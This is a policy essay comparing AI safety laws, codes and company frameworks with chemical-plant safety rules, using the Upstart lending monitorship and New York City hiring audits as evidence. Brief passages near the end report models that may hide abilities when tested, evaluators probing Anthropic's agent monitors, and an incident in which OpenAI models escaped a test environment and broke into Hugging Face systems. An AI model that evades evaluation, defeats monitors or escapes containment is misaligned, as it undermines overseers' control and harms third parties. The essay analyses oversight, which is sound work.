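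The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the amended text, shows that the provider (the company that develops the system) will have to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, the provider must add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and it must give users information and, if needed, training. This is a short version of the hierarchy of controls. It requires the provider to reduce risk, so as written it is stronger than a mandate that requires only analysis.

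"Technically feasible" does not mention cost, which makes it narrower than the American chemical definitions. The EU's first draft, from 2021, was stricter still and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". But other parts of Article 9 may allow providers to consider cost. Paragraph 4 refers to "an appropriate balance" when carrying out the measures, and paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by providing information.

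Paragraph 3 has much the same flaw as Contra Costa County's definition of inherently safer systems, which covers only feasible ones. A provider that believes it can do nothing reasonable about a risk could leave that risk out of the analysis, and then nobody would have to judge whether it was acceptable. A court would probably prefer a milder reading, in which providers don't have to answer for things they don't control, such as how many people a welfare office employs to hear appeals. A reviewer should still ask which risks the provider excluded and why.

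The article requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. The provider will usually make the first judgment, because the Act lets most providers of stand-alone systems carry out their own assessment before sale. National authorities can later demand the documents and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a paper on the drafts of the law, examines who decides how much risk is acceptable.

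Article 9 would require the welfare office's supplier to make its chosen model as safe as is technically feasible, but not to examine whether a program that flags missing documents would be enough. An inspector could argue that "adequate design" includes choosing a simpler model. This would be easier to argue if the article required the supplier to record which simpler models it had considered.

### The EU code and its reference models

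A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It legally requires providers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance with that duty, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

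A company that signs the code must identify and analyse its model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may not proceed until the risks are acceptable. This goes well beyond a duty to study. However, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them and include a safety margin, but nobody sets a risk limit for all companies.

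The code lists examples of safeguards without ranking them. It puts filtering dangerous material out of the training data, the closest example to an inherently safer design, alongside monitoring the model's answers and limiting who may use it. The safeguards need only be "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The company also has to compare the model's risks with and without its safeguards. This helps in judging the safeguards, but the comparison involves only one model.

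A different comparison determines how much outside scrutiny a model gets. Under Appendix 2 of the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, the safe reference model. Three conditions apply:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
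- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, the company does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk, give outsiders free access to the model for further testing after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. It still has to do its own assessment of the model and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

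The purpose is sensible. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the smaller two similar safeguards, it has little reason to repeat all the work for them.

The rules for choosing a reference model are less strict than the rules for the comparison. A model qualifies if it has been through the full assessment or was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. In either case, the company must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore become the standard of safety without having been assessed under the code. A rival's model is rarely eligible, because the company would need all the information required to assess it in full, including its parameters (the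 numbers that make up a trained model).

Minor increases in capability could also add up, because the code lets companies disregard any that do not materially increase the risk. Suppose each new model is 2% more capable than the last and serves as the reference for the next. After ten steps, the newest model is about 22% more capable than the only one that outsiders tested, although no single step looked important. The code may not allow this, since a reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the "full" assessment, and a model that skipped outside evaluation arguably has not. A clearer rule would require an outside evaluation of every reference model.

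If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that time, unless the company or the Commission finds its risks unacceptable.

Under one clause of the code, a company does not have to follow the security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Guarding the weaker model against theft does little good when thieves can get a better one free. But rivals can directly widen the exemption, because it covers more models each time somebody publishes a stronger one. The clause also refers to capabilities in general, so it is unclear whether it exempts a model that is weaker overall but better at, for example, writing malicious software.

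Companies can also avoid outside evaluation if they cannot find qualified evaluators. This is a feasibility clause, but a fairly good one, because it describes the search the company should make, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The chemical rules have no comparable search test for an operator who claims that no supplier can provide a safer design.

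The AI Office reviews the reports. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code with fines, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The experts who chaired the drafting expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, which would give it far more reviewers per company than any of the chemical regulators had per plant.

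### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a developer must publish a frontier safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways.

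The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. Before releasing a model, it must also publish a report with a summary of its risk assessments. The law does not prescribe any threshold or safeguard, so it needs no feasibility clause. It also doesn't require the developer to consider a less capable model.

No official approves the framework. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks the law, for example by ignoring its own framework, but SB 53 gives the state no power to order changes to a model. The state can therefore enforce what a developer promises in its framework, but the developer can leave it little to enforce by promising little. The developer may also revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

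SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does compare a model with other sources of information. It excludes risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore disregard a model's ability to repeat a public textbook. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival's chatbot, so one company's weaker safeguards do not reduce other companies' legal duties.

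New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have let the state challenge the release itself. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

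Illinois has followed California and New York with SB 315. Its main addition to their model is independent third-party audits, according to *A view from DC* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An auditor can find out whether a developer follows its framework without judging whether the framework is any good.

### Rules for US government agencies

The welfare office would face a different rule if it were a federal agency. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds agencies but not private companies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing, human oversight and an impact assessment. They must stop using a system that does not comply.

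The impact assessment covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, data, cost and possible harm. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. This is better than the arrangement at Richmond, where the same people wrote the hazard analysis and searched for safer designs, but the reviewer still works for the agency that wants the system.

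The agency's chief AI officer can waive any minimum practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first reason resembles a chemical operator's claim that a new design would bring new hazards. The second is broader, because the memorandum does not define "unacceptable", and the officer deciding this works for the agency whose operations are at stake. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary, so outsiders can at least count the waivers.

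An earlier memorandum, M-24-10 from 2024, required an agency that could not measure an AI system's benefits in numbers to show that AI was better suited to the task than alternative strategies. This requirement concerned usefulness, not safety, and neither memorandum requires an agency to look for the safest way to do the job. The welfare office could comply by showing that the model processes applications better than caseworkers do, without checking whether it makes fewer harmful mistakes.

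### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals as they stood on December 4. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It was introduced in the House on July 23 and sent to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. The July version separated two kinds of review, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill: licensed organisations would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, and auditors would check whether developers followed those frameworks. Richmond's inspectors mostly did the second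 kind, so a separate review of adequacy would be an improvement. But the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so the licensed organisations would have no fixed level to measure against.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Developers would have to persuade the regulator before going ahead, as operators of British offshore installations do.

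The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet government standards. Officials could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop new models. This provision comes closer than any other text here to Kletz's idea of reducing the hazard itself, but it gives the regulator a power and does not oblige developers to study less capable designs. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long given the pace of AI.

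Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the version that Politico published in October. Evaluators would periodically assess a company and its models, and the company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

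Several clauses in Anthropic's draft bill resemble clauses in the chemical rules. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. To stop a model, the department would have to convince a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the government, whereas Contra Costa County puts it on the plant operator.

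The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim cites a critic who objects that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the government would already have to prove a grave and imminent risk. But a statute that lists only the harms of blocking a model invites one-sided accounts like those chemical operators can produce.

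In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft does not contain everything the company would like to see in law. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company will revise it.

Outsiders cannot apply the five questions to one other federal text. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models in August but did not publish it. The think tank argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice.

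### Risk measured against competitors

Frontier safety frameworks are company policies. A company can rewrite its framework at any time unless a law or contract requires it to keep the text, so a reviewer should always note the version. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists those in use in November 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0). In all three, the company's response to a risk can depend on its competitors.

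OpenAI's version 2 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and remain more protective than the other developer.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's commitment to delay a dangerous model now depends partly on whether it believes it is ahead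 of its competitors.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework refers more to what other companies do to protect people than to what they have released. It says that some safeguards have much less value unless all developers use them, and that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that gives instructions for a weapon, a second company protects hardly anyone by making its own model refuse. This reasoning causes problems when every company follows it, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

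Here is an example with invented numbers. With the models already available, the chance of a successful large attack is 10 in 10,000 a year. Every developer follows the rule that a new model may add no more than 5 in 10,000 to the existing risk. The first developer releases a model that adds 4, which brings the risk to 14. A competitor then measures from 14 and adds another 4, bringing it to 18. After five such releases the risk has reached 30, three times the original level, and every developer has followed the rule. If they had all measured from the original 10, with a limit of 15, the second release would have broken the rule.

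OpenAI's conditions make such a drift less likely, particularly the one about overall risk. But the duty to remain more protective than the other developer is weak on its own, because a company can keep loosening its safeguards as a careless competitor does, provided its own stay slightly stronger. In the chemical industry, this would be like a waterworks removing its leak detectors because the refinery next door holds far more toxic gas.

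A permanently fixed baseline has the opposite problem, since it may require expensive safeguards against something any user can already do with a free model. A developer could deal with both problems by reporting the risk its model adds alongside the total risk since a fixed date. Readers could then see a small addition to a large and growing total. California's approach of leaving other AI models out of the baseline is simpler, and regulators could apply it to frameworks as well as to the definition of risk.

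These clauses can also affect legal compliance. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. If such a framework allows weaker safeguards after a competitor's release, a developer that weakens its safeguards in that situation has arguably complied. Anthropic publishes a separate framework for SB 53, so a reviewer has to check which document the law makes binding.

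### The texts side by side

In the table, "binding" means a government can enforce the text or that agencies must follow it. Companies choose whether to sign the voluntary code, and they write the company policies themselves. No row includes a duty to study a less capable model, or no AI at all, as a safer alternative.

| Text | Kind and status in December 2026 | What must be studied | Compared with | Limiting words | Who reviews, and with what power |
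|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Binding law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risks of the chosen system | A level "judged to be acceptable" | "Technically feasible", "reasonably" | Usually the provider first; authorities can order correction or withdrawal |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code under a binding law | Systemic risks of the chosen model | The company's own criteria; for some duties, a reference model or a downloadable one | "Appropriate", "acceptable" | AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators; the Commission can require restriction or recall |
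| California, SB 53 | Binding law; in force | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own method | The developer's thresholds; public information from non-AI sources does not count as a risk | The definition of catastrophic risk | No approval; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding law; applies from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The developer's thresholds | Much the same as in California | A new state office oversees developers; the state can seek penalties |
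| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies; issued in April 2025 | Purpose, benefit, cost and impacts of the chosen system | The expected benefit | "Unacceptable impediment", in the waiver clause | A reviewer inside the agency; the agency must stop non-compliant uses |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised since July | Whether the developer's framework is adequate | No binding federal standard | "Imminent" catastrophic risk, in the July version | Licensed organisations; Commerce could block a model |
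| MONITOR Act | Bill | The model, before release | The conditions for approval | Release needs approval | Independent organisations test; the regulator could refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The model, before internal use or release | Government standards | Most measures start after 18 months | Government evaluators; Commerce could block a model, and officials could limit growth in capabilities |
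| Anthropic's draft | Draft under revision | Catastrophic risks of models and company practices | No government standard | "Imminent" risk above a set size | Self-certified evaluators; a court could block a model at Commerce's request |
| Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Company policy; versions change | Severe risks of the company's own models | The company's thresholds and, in part, its competitors | Whatever the company writes | The company, plus any outsiders it admits; it can delay or restrict its own model |

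## Which failures recur when AI systems are analysed

None of the AI rules and company frameworks described so far requires a search for safer alternatives, so they have produced no record to compare with New Jersey's. The nearest evidence comes from a lender that let outsiders search for a fairer version of its model, and from a New York City law under which employers publish tests of their hiring software. Both cases concern discrimination, and neither involves the most capable models. Any conclusion drawn from them about the developers of those models is an inference, though there is some direct evidence of how those developers treat their own frameworks.

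### Feasibility: the search for a fairer lending model

Operators of AI systems have almost the same power as chemical plant operators to decide what is feasible. The best evidence comes from Upstart, an American company whose machine-learning model predicts whether loan applicants will default or repay early. Banks and investors fund the loans, and Upstart earns a fee on each one.

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that Upstart's use of education data made loans more expensive for graduates of colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor had to look for less discriminatory alternatives that maintained the model's "predictiveness".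 The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, also had Upstart research less discriminatory models "that meet legitimate business needs". Neither text specified how much accuracy an alternative could lose.

Federal lending rules then recognised disparate impact, under which a practice could be illegal because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. A lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would reasonably meet the same need. Formally, this was a duty to adopt a fairer model, much like Contra Costa County's duty to adopt feasible safer systems.

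Relman Colfax's *Third Report of the Independent Monitor* (2022) describes the search. The monitor found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. Under the monitor's method, this gap triggered the search but did not prove a violation. The monitor tried many combinations of the model's inputs and training settings, retrained the model each time, and recorded its accuracy and approval gap. It would not recommend a version that created a significant new gap for another group, such as women.

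Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, where lower is better. It splits its past loans into groups, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this for every group. The average score depends partly on chance. The monitor calculated that on fresh data of the same kind, the average would be within 10 points of the reported one about 68% of the time. The monitor therefore treated an alternative as viable if its average error was no more than 10 points higher than that of Upstart's model.

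Two of the alternatives show what was at stake.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Viable under the monitor's 10-point limit | Yes | No |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Small enough that it would not have triggered a search |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

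The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its existing model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead asked the company to apply the same method to later versions.

According to Relman Colfax's *Fourth and Final Report of the Independent Monitor* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It improved the discrimination tests it runs before every model update, and it now searches for alternatives when any tested group's approval rate falls below the 90% mark. But it rejected the monitor's test for whether an alternative is viable, and the monitorship ended without the two sides agreeing on another.

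Upstart's statistical argument is better than the outcome might suggest, because it compares two models on the same loans. If a batch of loans is unusually hard to predict, both models do badly on it, and the shared error cancels out in the comparison. A difference of 4.8 points can therefore be real even when each model's average is uncertain by 10 points. The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter in business.

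The monitor had some evidence for this from two simplified models it trained on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the other on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of those later loans. The result is only suggestive, because the monitor had used some later data to choose the fairer model's inputs. Model 2 was also about as good as Upstart's model at identifying borrowers who would default.

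Still, the monitor's limit measures statistical uncertainty, not how much a loss of accuracy matters. The limit shrinks as a company tests on more data. With the larger number of test groups that Upstart normally uses, it would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would have narrowly passed. A company with poor data would have to accept a much larger loss of accuracy than one with very good data, which might have to accept almost none. It would be better to agree on a tolerable loss before the search begins. According to the monitor, some lenders already do this, for example by allowing a 5% drop in their chosen measure.

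Upstart's own test has a worse flaw: the company picks its existing model because it scores best on the error measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly lower. The monitor warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that even an elaborate testing protocol could become "window-dressing". Upstart offered its own alternative, which it said could bring substantial improvements, but according to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, the monitor did not validate that claim.

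The law that might have settled the dispute has since become weaker. A CFPB rule effective July 21, 2026 removed disparate impact from the main federal regulation on credit discrimination, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau had already stopped using the concept in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Disparate impact survives in federal housing law and in some state laws, so Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the largest effects elsewhere, including on unsecured personal loans, which were Upstart's main business. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* leaves open whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute. For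 now, a lender that finds something like Model 2 for such loans has much less reason to fear a federal regulator if it rejects the model.

### Cost: who loses when the model changes

Objections about cost recur in another form. Switching to Model 2 required no new equipment, so the usual objection about equipment prices hardly applied. The switch would have meant a small loss of accuracy, which would have affected mainly the banks and investors. Upstart's own fee income would have risen because more applicants would have accepted loans. But the company depends on investors who care a great deal about accuracy, and it argued that it could not accept losses that an ordinary bank might.

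The 3.6% loss of profit is also less reliable than it appears. To calculate it, the monitor had to assume that the existing model's predictions were true, so a model that disagreed with them would tend to look unprofitable. The monitor knew this assumption was false. All three models predicted too many defaults, so some of the people they would have refused would have repaid. Treating the existing model's predictions as true is like pricing a new alkylation unit on the assumption that the old one will never leak.

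The estimate leaves out the benefit to people who would have got a loan only under Model 2. The monitor was not trying to measure social cost, and it did check whether Model 2 would lend to more people who couldn't repay. But a company that decided on these figures alone would be counting only its own losses, as the waterworks does.

### Documentation: hiring audits and company frameworks

Of the five failures, this one has the most evidence in AI. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates. They must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not require them to fix a biased tool or consider another one.

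The main result of each audit is an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 95% of employers for which they found no audit did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether it does. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much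 weight each says it gives the score. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Their sample came mostly from employers that recruit graduates of Cornell University, so the figures may differ for warehouses or shops. Contra Costa County's definition of inherently safer systems has a similar loophole, which lets an operator leave an awkward option out of its report.

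The audits that employers published were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with worse results kept them private, because publishing a low ratio can invite a lawsuit. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 for a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results need not conflict, because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half the reports would contain at least one such ratio.

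Data quality was a bigger concern. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. If those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, 28% of the ratios could in fact have been below 0.8, depending on whom the tool selected. Some auditors had tested tools on made-up applicants, and in at least one case a random-number function had supplied the scores, so the audit did not measure the tool at all. The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other employers, so a company can publish an audit that gives readers little information about its own hiring.

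The city caught little of this. New York's State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

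Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that conducts the audits that Local Law 144 requires, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city cited limited resources and declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is probably true, but such evidence would be hard to find under a law that lets employers exempt themselves quietly.

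There is less evidence about the developers of the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outside checks on whether they follow their safety frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised audits. Such audits would also face disputes over what a framework requires. One arose after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a programming model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model in case it deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but also called its own wording "ambiguous". In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were asking whether the company had properly implemented the same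 safeguards for models it uses internally.

The public record does not show who is right about the safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the clause, interprets it and can clarify it after a complaint, so it has more control over its duty than Chevron had at Richmond, where the company could not rewrite the county's ordinance.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions of developers' frameworks. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the important changes, the developer's own account of the revision did not identify the specific change and its direction, and for 30% it did not mention even the general subject. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones.

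These figures need some caution because AI models did most of the coding and no second person checked it independently. Counting commitments also treats a minor promise the same as a major one. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute reached a similar view by a different method. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* adds that the companies' newer frameworks are fuller but "have weak teeth".

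Neither source shows that a developer's models became more dangerous as a result. The sources do show that documentation can also fail when a developer changes the standard to keep its file in order. At Richmond, the written standard stayed the same while the pipe got thinner.

### Benchmarks: the same test for two models

The missing benchmark is a smaller problem for AI, at least for measurement. Anyone with access to two models can give them the same loan applications or dangerous requests, whereas nobody can put two refineries through the same accident. Upstart's monitor could report that Model 2 was 4.8 points less accurate, while engineers still argue about whether hydrofluoric or sulfuric acid is safer overall.

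The result of a shared test still depends on the data, as the monitor found when a gap of 8.9 points shrank to 0.4 on later loans. Tests also stop separating models once nearly all of them get nearly full marks. If one model refuses 199 of 200 dangerous requests and another refuses 198, the second has failed twice as often, but the difference is a single request and could easily be luck. A tester would need about 4,700 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. That is feasible for software, whereas New Jersey would have to wait many decades for enough accidents to make a similar comparison.

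A developer may also be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI says in *GPT-5.3-Codex* that it had no definitive evidence that the model was highly capable in cybersecurity, but treated it that way because it could not rule this out. Under a framework that required proof before safeguards applied, OpenAI would not have had to be this cautious.

An AI model may behave better, or hide an ability, if it can tell that someone is evaluating it, whereas a pipe in a chemical plant corrodes at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching. If one model scores as safer than another on the same test, it may only be better at recognising tests. Checking this requires realistic tests or records of how the models behave in ordinary use.

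A good result on one hazard is also weak evidence about another. Upstart's monitor found no sign that any single input was a proxy for an applicant's race, yet the approval gap for Black applicants remained. New York's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool can do well in them and still screen out disabled or older candidates.

The failure to decide what score is good enough recurs in full. New York's law sets no minimum ratio. Upstart accepted the 90% trigger for a search but, citing operating costs, planned to use its newest search method to reduce disparities only if the ratio fell below 80%. Frameworks for the most capable models typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer can therefore measure precisely how two models differ even though no one has decided which difference would matter.

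### Expertise: evaluators inside the companies

Lack of expertise is becoming a smaller problem at two of the leading developers, but there is no sign of that elsewhere. In New York City, the department that enforced the hiring law did its reviews without consulting the technical experts in another city office, so hiring more experts would not have fixed that failure.

Outside evaluators of the most capable models have mostly tested them before release through a remote connection, without seeing how the developer uses them internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes giving evaluators access similar to an employee's instead. In March 2026 one person from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.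 Three working weeks is about 120 hours, close to the 150 that California's workplace regulator spent at the Richmond refinery in more than six years.

The second visit, in July and August, was harder. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

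The chief executives of both companies have since committed to giving independent evaluators this kind of access, and Anthropic's has committed to an ongoing arrangement, according to Charnock and colleagues. An evaluator who worked full time at one company would spend about 200 days a year there, more than the 80 to 150 days that British inspectors spend at a refinery.

Public bodies could match that in numbers. If the EU AI Office had the 100 safety staff that the experts behind the EU code recommended, and supervised 5 to 15 companies, it would have about 7 to 20 people for each. The bodies differ more in access and powers. The embedded evaluators have the most access but cannot order developers to do anything. The AI Office mainly reads reports that developers send it, but the Commission can have a model restricted or recalled. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart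 began as testing bodies that work by agreement with developers, so they have technical staff but not a regulator's powers.

Knowledge of the system is therefore separated from power over it, as it was at Richmond, where this hampered oversight, even though the evaluators know far more about the system than Richmond's inspectors did. The evaluators also need the developer's invitation, and a developer that dislikes a report could offer narrower terms next time. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a route for taking serious concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government body. Without recourse to a government body, an evaluator who finds a hazard comparable to Chevron's thin pipe can publish the finding but cannot make the developer fix it.

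### Faster replacement, cheaper trials and stronger competition

Chemical companies' best objection to these duties was that safer designs are easiest to adopt before a plant is built. This objection is much weaker for AI because developers replace their models every few months, whereas the pipe that burst at Richmond was 36 years old. If a fairer or safer design comes too late for one version of a model, developers may be able to use it in the next.

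A company can also replace its model before the analysis is finished, as Upstart did during its monitor's review. A company could then reject every finding as being about an old version. The remedy is to make the search for alternatives part of each update, with the result due before the new model goes into use.

Alternatives are also often cheaper to test. Upstart's monitor trained many versions of the model and tested them on past loans, without affecting any real applicants. To learn how a new alkylation process performs at full scale, a refinery has to build it or rely on evidence from a plant that has. AI's cost advantage is probably smaller for the most capable models, because retraining one from scratch is very expensive. But a developer can cheaply test a smaller model, tighter limits on what the model may do, or filtered training data in a small-scale run.

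Competition discourages safer alternatives, because a safer model may be less accurate or capable, which makes it harder to sell. Upstart, for example, said its investors would not tolerate less accurate predictions. Developers also retreated from commitments to pause as models became more capable. This is consistent with the same pressure, although they may also have found that some early promises were badly drafted or impractical.

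If this is right, an AI company can usually find and test a safer alternative more easily than a chemical plant can, but has a stronger commercial reason to reject it. Who judges that rejection would then matter even more for AI than it did for refineries. This inference rests on one lender and a few years of company policies, and a study of several developers could easily overturn it.

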